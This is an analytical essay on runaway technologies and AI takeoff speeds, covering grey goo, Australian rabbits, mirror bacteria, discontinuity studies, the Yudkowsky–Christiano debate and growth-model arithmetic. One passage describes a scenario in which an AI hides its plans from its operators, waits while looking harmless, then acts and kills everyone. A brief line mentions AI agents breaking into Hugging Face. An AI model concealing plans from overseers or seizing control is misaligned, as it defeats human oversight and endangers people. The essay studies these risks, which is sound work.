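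Travel would not slow the machines much. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to reach the whole globe from one place, but only six hours if somebody released them at 10,000 places. Sulphur would be more of an obstacle, because the designs of the time needed far more of it than living things contain. Waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

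Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Building things releases heat, and the Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. For the last doubling, in which the machines consume the remaining half of the living world, Freitas's formula gives a minimum time in seconds of

$$t = \frac{E}{2.8\times10^{7}\,T^{4} - 1.75\times10^{17}}$$

Here E is the heat released in joules and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The first term in the denominator is the power the Earth radiates at that temperature, and the second is the power it absorbs from the Sun. Freitas assumed 100 million joules per kilogram built, which makes E about 5 × 10²³. If the machines warm the planet by no more than 4°C, roughly the warming he thought climate monitoring would notice, the last doubling takes about 20 months.

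The twenty-month figure assumes that the machines replicate slowly enough to stay hidden. If they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the same formula gives about two weeks for the last doubling. The earlier doublings that the heat also slows take about as long again, which makes a month in all. That is slower than Drexler's "matter of days", but not by a comfortable margin. The result depends even more on how much energy the machines are assumed to need. Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might need a thousandth as much, in which case the last doubling could take about twenty minutes. Freitas thought this unlikely, since plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

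McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, found a gap in the argument. The machines would not have to digest all living matter to kill it. If they turned a tenth of it into copies and merely cut up the rest, they could spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. He also objected that noticing a threat early does not guarantee containing it, and gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples.

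Nobody has built such a machine. Freitas thought one was very unlikely to appear by accident, because it is hard to design a machine that can eat every kind of living matter. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix added that useful miniature factories need not be able to survive in the wild. The heat calculation limits how fast the destruction could happen. But that limit depends on how efficient the machines are and on what counts as destruction, so it is less reassuring than the 1946 calculation.

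### Rabbits in Australia

Late in 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, released about two dozen rabbits on his estate to shoot. The risk looked small, because settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788 and none of those released on the mainland had spread widely. Joel Alves and colleagues traced most of the mainland's rabbits back to Austin's in a 2022 genetic study. They think his rabbits spread because they had wild ancestors, whereas earlier imports had mostly been tame.

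By the usual account, within about ten years people could kill two million rabbits a year without visibly reducing the population. Growing from 24 rabbits to two million takes about 16 doublings, so the population must have doubled every seven months or faster. In open country the rabbits spread by around 100 kilometres a year, and in about half a century they had occupied most of the land they live on today.

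Attempts to stop the rabbits came late and mostly failed. In 1887 the government of New South Wales offered a prize of £25,000 for a way to exterminate them, but never awarded it. Western Australia began a fence in 1901 and had built more than 3,000 kilometres of fencing by 1907, but rabbits got past it before it was finished. The first measure that worked across the continent was the myxoma virus, which scientists released in 1950, 91 years after Austin released his rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Then milder strains became dominant, the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, and numbers partly recovered. A second virus escaped from an island test site in 1995, before the authorities had approved its release.

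The spread of rabbits in Australia counts as a runaway because they multiplied faster than people could respond, even though their doubling time was roughly two million times as long as the Slammer worm's. The slower growth gave Australians time to act, and they could see the rabbits and shoot them, but they could not agree on and carry out anything that worked faster than the rabbits bred.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explained why people often fail to control a technology while it is still easy to control. When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know which effects will be harmful. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In 1860 a few men with guns could have ended Australia's rabbit problem in a week, but they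 had no reason to. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. Some decisions can't easily be reversed even on the first day, such as publishing the weights of an AI model, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it.

### Mirror bacteria

The dilemma does not always hold, because people sometimes see the danger while change is still easy. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. None exists, and no natural organism could evolve into one by small steps.

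In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* that making a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins fit only the normal forms. A mirror bacterium might therefore go unnoticed inside people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it for the same reason. Adamala and her co-authors judged that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make them or fund attempts to do so. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

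The group had looked for a limit that would rule out a runaway, like the one that rules out a burning atmosphere. A shortage of food would slow a mirror bacterium but might not stop it. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror cell, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can live on them.

Later objections have been more about how far off mirror cells are and how much research to give up than about whether to release one. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping work on mirror molecules. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her co-authors had also wanted to allow that work, so the dispute is mostly about the point between making molecules and making cells at which research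 should stop. It remains uncertain how well a mirror bacterium would grow outdoors, and testing this directly would require making one.

### How often technologies jump

Another way to judge a claim is to check how often anything like it has happened before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the largest attempt to do this for sudden technical progress. The researchers collected inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by asking the public for suggestions. They then looked for measurements related to each one, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

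The researchers expressed the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump counts as 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump stand out.

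Researchers found 88 jumps across 38 trends, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large. Many were based on patchy data, and only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables under the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

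These are jumps in a measurement, and few of them resemble a runaway. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but it lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, does find a link between jumps and faster growth afterwards. Growth sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A sudden jump is therefore some reason to expect more fast progress, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

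Grace also explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped by sixteen years' worth of improvement. Someone who had followed both range and speed could have predicted the jump. The same was true of intercontinental missiles, which have to fly extremely fast to reach another continent.

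### What a record of survival can prove

The study gives no simple base rate for AI. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and found a large, robust one in 32% of them, so that figure is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Famous scares are also a biased sample, because people remember only the most dramatic ones. A list made in advance avoids some of this bias. *Potentially Runaway Technologies* named six candidates in 1994, including nanotechnology, nuclear power and artificial intelligence. None has yet grown beyond people's ability to shut it down, but some of the six hardly exist even now, so they have had little chance to.

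The result also depends on what one compares. The *Great Eastern*'s jump in ship size shrinks from about 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13 if one assumes that ship sizes were already on an accelerating curve. Nuclear weapons made a huge jump in energy per kilogram but no clear one in energy per dollar. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one side argues that the bomb seemed sudden partly because people overlook the long effort to produce uranium and plutonium. The other replies that anyone can make a jump disappear by picking the right measure and period. Mirror bacteria look fairly safe compared with engineered laboratory microbes, but much less safe compared with species that people have released on new continents.

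A clean record is weak evidence even when the comparison is fair. If something has gone well n times out of n, and the trials were alike and independent, the highest risk per trial that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten false alarms this comes to about 26%, so the next scare could still have a one-in-four chance of being real. Actual scares are also neither alike nor independent.

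A clean safety record is even weaker evidence about disasters that would kill everyone, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose scientists on a thousand planets carry out the same experiment. If it has a 10% chance of killing everybody, people on about 900 planets will survive with a perfect safety record. If the chance is 50%, people on about 500 planets will have the same record. None of them can tell from the record which risk they faced. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a partial way around this for natural disasters. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that they are rare. That argument does not help with a new technology. The problem does not affect evidence from disasters that leave survivors, like the rabbits, or from physics calculations.

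This is why the physicists were right to dismiss atmospheric ignition even though they had no relevant precedents: they had a limit and could say how far the bomb was from it. The early confidence about rabbits was unsound because Austin's neighbours had only seventy years of harmless precedents to go on. A calculation alone is not enough. Bravo's designers had one too, but it was a best estimate, which leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. The 1946 report assumed the most dangerous value for every uncertain number and still found that the air would not burn.

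## Why researchers disagree about a sudden jump in capability

Nobody has a calculation for artificial intelligence like the one that ruled out an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. Researchers instead base their arguments about sudden jumps on evolution, economic history and the way inventions usually develop. Most agree that AI could one day speed up its own development enormously, but they disagree about what comes just before, especially whether weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then.

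### One project or thousands of small improvements

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI capability could jump suddenly, in a long series of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for such a jump.) Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself from unremarkable to far beyond human ability. This could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on each other's work.

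Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to develop them in private and then take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan could work. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

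Yudkowsky thought the loop in Engelbart's case was too weak because better tools did not change the brains of the people designing them, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements. He described several ways in which steady effort could produce a sudden result. One improvement may make the next possible, as farming led to trade, debts and then writing. A single idea, such as calculus, may make a whole class of problems easy to solve. A feedback loop may also cross a threshold. Fermi calculated that his reactor would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, so anyone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

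But crossing a threshold for growth does not cause a jump in size. The reaction in Fermi's pile passed its threshold and still grew slowly enough to control. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how fast an AI would improve, because he thought bottlenecks and lucky discoveries would make any quantitative forecast unreliable. He made only a qualitative forecast.

Hanson's other argument was that innovations spread. He said that one competitor tends to get far ahead of the rest when success depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when it depends on many minor ones or when rivals can see what the leader is doing. Chimpanzees could not copy the improvements in human brains, because useful genes rarely cross between species. People can copy each other, so the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a smaller advantage over their neighbours than humans gained over chimpanzees.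 Hanson asked why an AI's discoveries would not spread in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can install a better learning method in a human brain, so people would fall behind even if AIs shared everything. He also doubted that AIs would share much, because projects with different designs could not easily exchange what their systems had learned. In 2008, developers could not buy ready-made knowledge that would work in any AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the important improvements are few and easy to keep secret, or many and easy to copy.

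### The comparison with apes

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is that humans became far more capable than other apes after fairly small biological changes. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but the gap in ability is much wider, since only humans can build spacecraft that reach the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a few changes to the right design can open up a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such changes.

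Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or inventing technology. Evolution improves the traits it selects for in small steps, but other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the easy improvements early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that spends years perfecting its products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap once it sets one up, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

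In a later exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could build a nuclear plant. He concluded that some designs without very general ability must be only a small change away from having it, so developers who are pushing for usefulness could still reach it abruptly.

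This shows that such a jump is possible, but it is only one case, and its speed is hard to translate to AI. Seven million years is about 1.4% of the time since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced. People with modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a rocket, so part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must come from knowledge people accumulated and passed on. That fits Hanson's picture at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

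### Christiano's test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the main modern case for gradual change. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would still be extremely useful, so by the time the best system arrives, people should already be using its predecessors throughout the economy, and its makers should have close competitors.

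Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

"Slow" is a misleading word for this. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, while world output now grows by about 3% a year and takes roughly 25 years to double. *Hyperbolic growth*, an earlier post by Christiano, lists the doubling times since the year 0. The first doubling took about a thousand years, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15. A "slow" takeoff therefore needs growth almost four times as fast as during that 15-year doubling. Christiano imagined a phase in which output grows by around 50% a year, and expected growth to speed up further within years, not decades.

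Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, makes the same point with a different measure. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and then takes only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, machines first have to automate the physical work of making chips as well, so the world takes a few years to become unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of extreme risks expect neither, and think automated science would only keep progress going or speed it up a little.

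History mostly supports Christiano's expectation that each doubling of output comes after an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for exceptions and found a likely one around 9000 BC, when farming began. Output had probably not doubled during the previous 24,000 years. Records from that period are sparse, so this is only weak evidence that growth has jumped in this sense before.

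Yudkowsky replied that economic output may show little change beforehand. In his main scenario, it keeps growing by about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He argued that an earlier system can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Rules and habits also hold back useful inventions. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval take up most of the time after that, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

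He also argued that a small gain in ability could abruptly change what an AI does. A system that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has a reason to wait and look harmless, but if it becomes able to hide all of them, it has a reason to act. A graph of economic output would not show that the system was waiting.

These objections are stronger against the test than against the idea behind it, because they explain why output could be a poor measure of what AI can do but not why the ability itself should jump. Christiano's argument against such a jump, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

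The test can also give a verdict of "fast" when nothing jumps at all. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Call human output 1, and suppose it stays constant. Let a be AI output, and let it multiply by g every year. Total output first doubles within a year when

$$1 + g\,a = 2\,(1+a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{1}{g-2}$$

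The table extends his example to several growth rates.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% of human output | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | On the boundary |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Fast |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% | Fast |

AI output grows at a constant rate in every row. If it grows tenfold a year, the economy's total output rises by only an eighth over four years and then doubles in the next year. Someone tracking only total output would see a sudden takeoff, while someone tracking only AI output would see a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

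In practice, people and AI are not perfect substitutes. If each does what the other is bad at, they produce more together than separately, and AI's contribution shows up earlier. Christiano gave about a 30% chance that one such difference, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore.

Christiano has become less confident in a slow takeoff. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at 30% when he published his argument in 2018, about one in three in 2022, and 40–50% in the later comment, written when AI revenue was in the billions of dollars a year. Most of that 40–50% was for scenarios close to the boundary in the table. He gave less than 10% to AI going almost directly from minor effects to superhuman ability, which is the possibility that matters most for a runaway within days.

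Tom Davidson modelled takeoff in detail, defining it as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, published in 2023, he estimated about a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than three months, a 25% chance of less than a year and a 50% chance of less than three years, assuming that AI can do all of these tasks by 2100. He warned that these estimates were not robust, especially the 10%.

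### A new kind of AI

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a sudden takeoff as the discovery of a single insight that turns pattern matchers into something truly intelligent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that somebody will probably make such a discovery. He does not think large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will become far more capable than people, however much their makers spend. He expects that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human cortex, will.

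Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a simple core that nobody has found yet. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which suggests to him one learning method repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He guesses that a human-level system using this core could run, and even learn from scratch, on about one gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superhuman ability might then take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He estimates that this would take two years or less in calendar time, and does not rule out one training run passing both points within the same week.

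Christiano argues that people will probably be using a slightly worse version first. Byrnes replies that language models became useful early because they imitate text that people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Until it could do that well, language models would be better at anything people wanted to pay for, so the slightly worse version would exist, but hardly anybody would use it or take it seriously.

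Critics replying below his post expect the first versions of a new method to be inefficient, so somebody would run one in a large data centre more than a year before anybody could run one on a graphics card. Developers could also make the new method useful sooner by combining it with language models and human examples. And a method with a simple core can still be slow to develop. An explanation of the core of today's language models would fit in about thirty pages, but getting them to work this well took many years.

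Both sides can cite Go as evidence. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best in about 25 hours of training. But Go programs as a whole had taken many years to pass through the human range. The same critic estimated that getting from a skilled player to far beyond the best takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero in support of his side of the 2008 debate, Hanson answered that success at one well-defined game is weak evidence of how many parts general intelligence needs.

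Byrnes argues that progress would be gradual only if something slow to fix limited a new method at every stage, and he cannot see what that would be. His critics suggest computing efficiency, since a method might start out a thousand times less efficient than the brain and need years to catch up. Evolution gives them some support, because the changes that led to the human brain mostly had to be useful at the time, so partial versions of the method must have worked. But one of the last changes could have made most of the difference. Nobody can settle this without building such a system, so Byrnes's numbers remain guesses, as he mostly acknowledges.

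### How much slow adoption and slow experiments limit AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, however fast research advances. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their factories. According to a survey the paper cites, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

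Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will double world output soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt a sudden jump in ability, because an AI that does AI research inside the company that built it needs no customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to be widely adopted either. Slow adoption could even make the effects more abrupt. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes that AI may improve a great deal while people delay using it, so that they eventually deploy a much more capable system all at once.

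In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches strong general intelligence, and that if people developed and deployed such a system in the near future, it would not be normal at all. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when that will happen.

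Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the limit in experiments instead of adoption. His model treats research as choosing which idea to test next. An agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, and a share r of all ideas are productive. The chance of choosing a productive one is r + (1 − r)β, so an agent with β₁ is faster than a less intelligent one with β₀ by a factor of

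$$M = \frac{r + (1-r)\,\beta_1}{r + (1-r)\,\beta_0} \;\le\; \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_0}$$

A perfect agent (β = 1) can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem is. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

Luuk derives the ceiling by assuming that intelligence affects only the choice of test, but a good scientist also designs quicker tests and learns more from each one. He also exempts purely digital work, where tests can be very fast. Much of AI research is digital, although large training runs still take months. His argument is therefore strongest for new physical technologies, such as factories and molecular machines, and applies less to how fast AI can improve its own software.

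### The record to late 2026

Broad measures of ability have risen without a jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The pace changed once. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Even so, the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra equals only about two years of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts did not count a step as a jump unless it equaled at least ten.

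Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and its o3 model scored about 76% that December. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, recorded a best score of about 0.5% when it released the games in March 2026. In September, it measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

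Steady progress can produce both patterns. In a common statistical model of tests, a system with ability C solves a share p of the problems in a benchmark of difficulty D, where

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(C-D)}}$$

Here s measures how similar in difficulty the problems are. If they are almost equally difficult, s is large, and a small increase in C raises the score from near zero to near the maximum. Combining benchmarks of many difficulties into one index obscures these jumps, so part of the index's smoothness comes from how it is built.

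Which of the two matters depends on whether AI's effect on the world behaves more like the index or like a single benchmark. In an Astral Codex Ten thought experiment, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 produces a minor research paper, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same. Christiano expects AI's many uses to have different thresholds, so that the total effect grows smoothly. Yudkowsky worries about one threshold that matters more than all the others. The record so far cannot show which view is right, because both predict a smooth index before that threshold.

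Some of the predictions made in 2008 can now be judged. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability before it could improve itself, and wrote that if it happened, it would "count as a hit against me to some degree". The rise of language models looks a lot like that. He was more definite that the same kind of AI would not keep improving only smoothly as it passed very clever people, and this prediction is only now becoming testable. Hanson was right that innovations would leak. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method about four months later. But Hanson expected copies of human brains to come before other kinds of human-level AI, and Yudkowsky was more nearly right in expecting general systems rather than a collection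 of specialised ones.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also found one question on which their forecasts clearly differed, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. By early 2022 Christiano had put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. This result should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view of takeoff relative to Christiano's, if their forecasts followed from those views. They may not have, since gradual progress that was faster than Christiano expected would have had the same result.

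AI revenue seems to support Christiano's gradual view. In 2023 he suggested treating the sudden view as a prediction that takeoff will begin while general AI systems earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. Reaching $100 billion without a takeoff rules out four of the six steps, which triples the odds in favour of the gradual view. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic appears to have passed $100 billion by August 2026, based on *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

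Byrnes rejected this calculation when Christiano proposed it. He thinks that language models are not an early form of the AI he is worried about, so their sales are no more useful for predicting takeoff than the conservation of energy is for predicting how quickly tritium decays. He could accept that language models might become as important as the internet and then level off. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must still think that earlier AI will not transform the world, and that rising revenue makes this harder to believe. Both points seem right. Rising revenue is evidence against a sudden takeoff in which earlier AI changes little, but it is not evidence for or against a takeoff caused by a method that nobody has invented.

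World output, the measure Christiano chose, was still growing by about 3% a year in 2026. Both the adoption argument and Yudkowsky's predict this, so it doesn't yet favor either. If output doubled within a single year before the end of the decade, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling first, so takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's test even if the AI behind it had improved smoothly.

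## How fast AI could improve itself, worked through in numbers

World output and AI revenue are late and indirect signs of how quickly AI could improve, because most AI research happens inside a few companies. A more direct approach is to model the feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. Depending on its inputs, such a model can describe a process that fades over decades or one that is over in less than three weeks. Most of that range comes from a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

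The calculations concern software, meaning the algorithms, code, data and training methods behind an AI model. A company can start using better software almost immediately, but better chips need factories that take years to build.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI, let A be the quality of the software, for example how little computing it needs to reach a given result, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then

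$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. λ describes how much extra researchers help, and doubling E multiplies the speed by 2^λ. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, the same team would add the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage gains would shrink.

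As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Writing E = kA, with k a constant, and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, progress fades. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

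$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Progress speeds up when the ratio r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. If research input doubles, software quality ends up 2^r times as high.

From here on, r means λ/β. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt under full automation. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 when λ = β, and they are nearly equal when β is close to 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, however, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

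The weakest step in the derivation is E = kA. It makes sense if A measures how efficiently an AI runs. If A measures how capable the AI is, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues admit that their assumption of simple proportion is questionable. Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. The equation could overstate progress, because even unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve little. It could also understate progress, because one brilliant researcher may find what a thousand mediocre ones would miss.

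### A year and a half before anything happens in days

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each time A doubles, the research workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Overall, the growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

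For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. Progress is ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

The table carries the same arithmetic further than they did.

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months elapsed | Pace of progress | Next doubling takes |
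|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 14.1 | 4 times today's | 5 weeks |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 11 times | 12 days |
| 11 | 2,048 | 18.0 | 20 times | 1 week |
| 18 | 260,000 | 18.9 | 130 times | 1 day |
| 30 | 1 billion | 19.0 | 3,300 times | 1 hour |

The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. No one expects the real process to follow the model that far, but even the earlier rows of the table include growth within days. That growth begins after about 11 doublings and 18 months, when the software is about 2,000 times as good as at the start. A thousandfold improvement within a single week becomes possible only after about 16 doublings, when the software is 65,000 times as good. On these numbers, AI takes many months, not days, to pass through the range just above human level, before it reaches the stage of growth within days.

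How much warning this gives depends on which sign people watch for. Anyone who starts counting when AI takes over the last research tasks has a year and a half. The pace of improvement is a poorer signal because it takes half of the 19 months to double, and once it reaches ten times today's, less than eight weeks remain until doublings take a day. A company or government that waited for unmistakable acceleration before preparing would have used up about nine-tenths of its time. Outsiders might have even less warning, since a company can use its best models internally before it releases them.

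### How much depends on r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the estimates behind these figures. It uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and compares its growth with the growth in software efficiency. The central values of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

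The next table shows how this uncertainty affects the timing. It changes only λ, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. The results are again arithmetic, not a published forecast.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First ten doublings take | Doublings shrink to a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 154% | 52 years | Never |
| 0.73 | 121% | 10 years | Never |
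| 1.00 | 100% | 3.8 years | Never |
| 1.20 | 87% | 26 months | 33 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1.90 | 53% | 10 months | 9 months |
| 3.21 | 21% | 6 months | 5 months |
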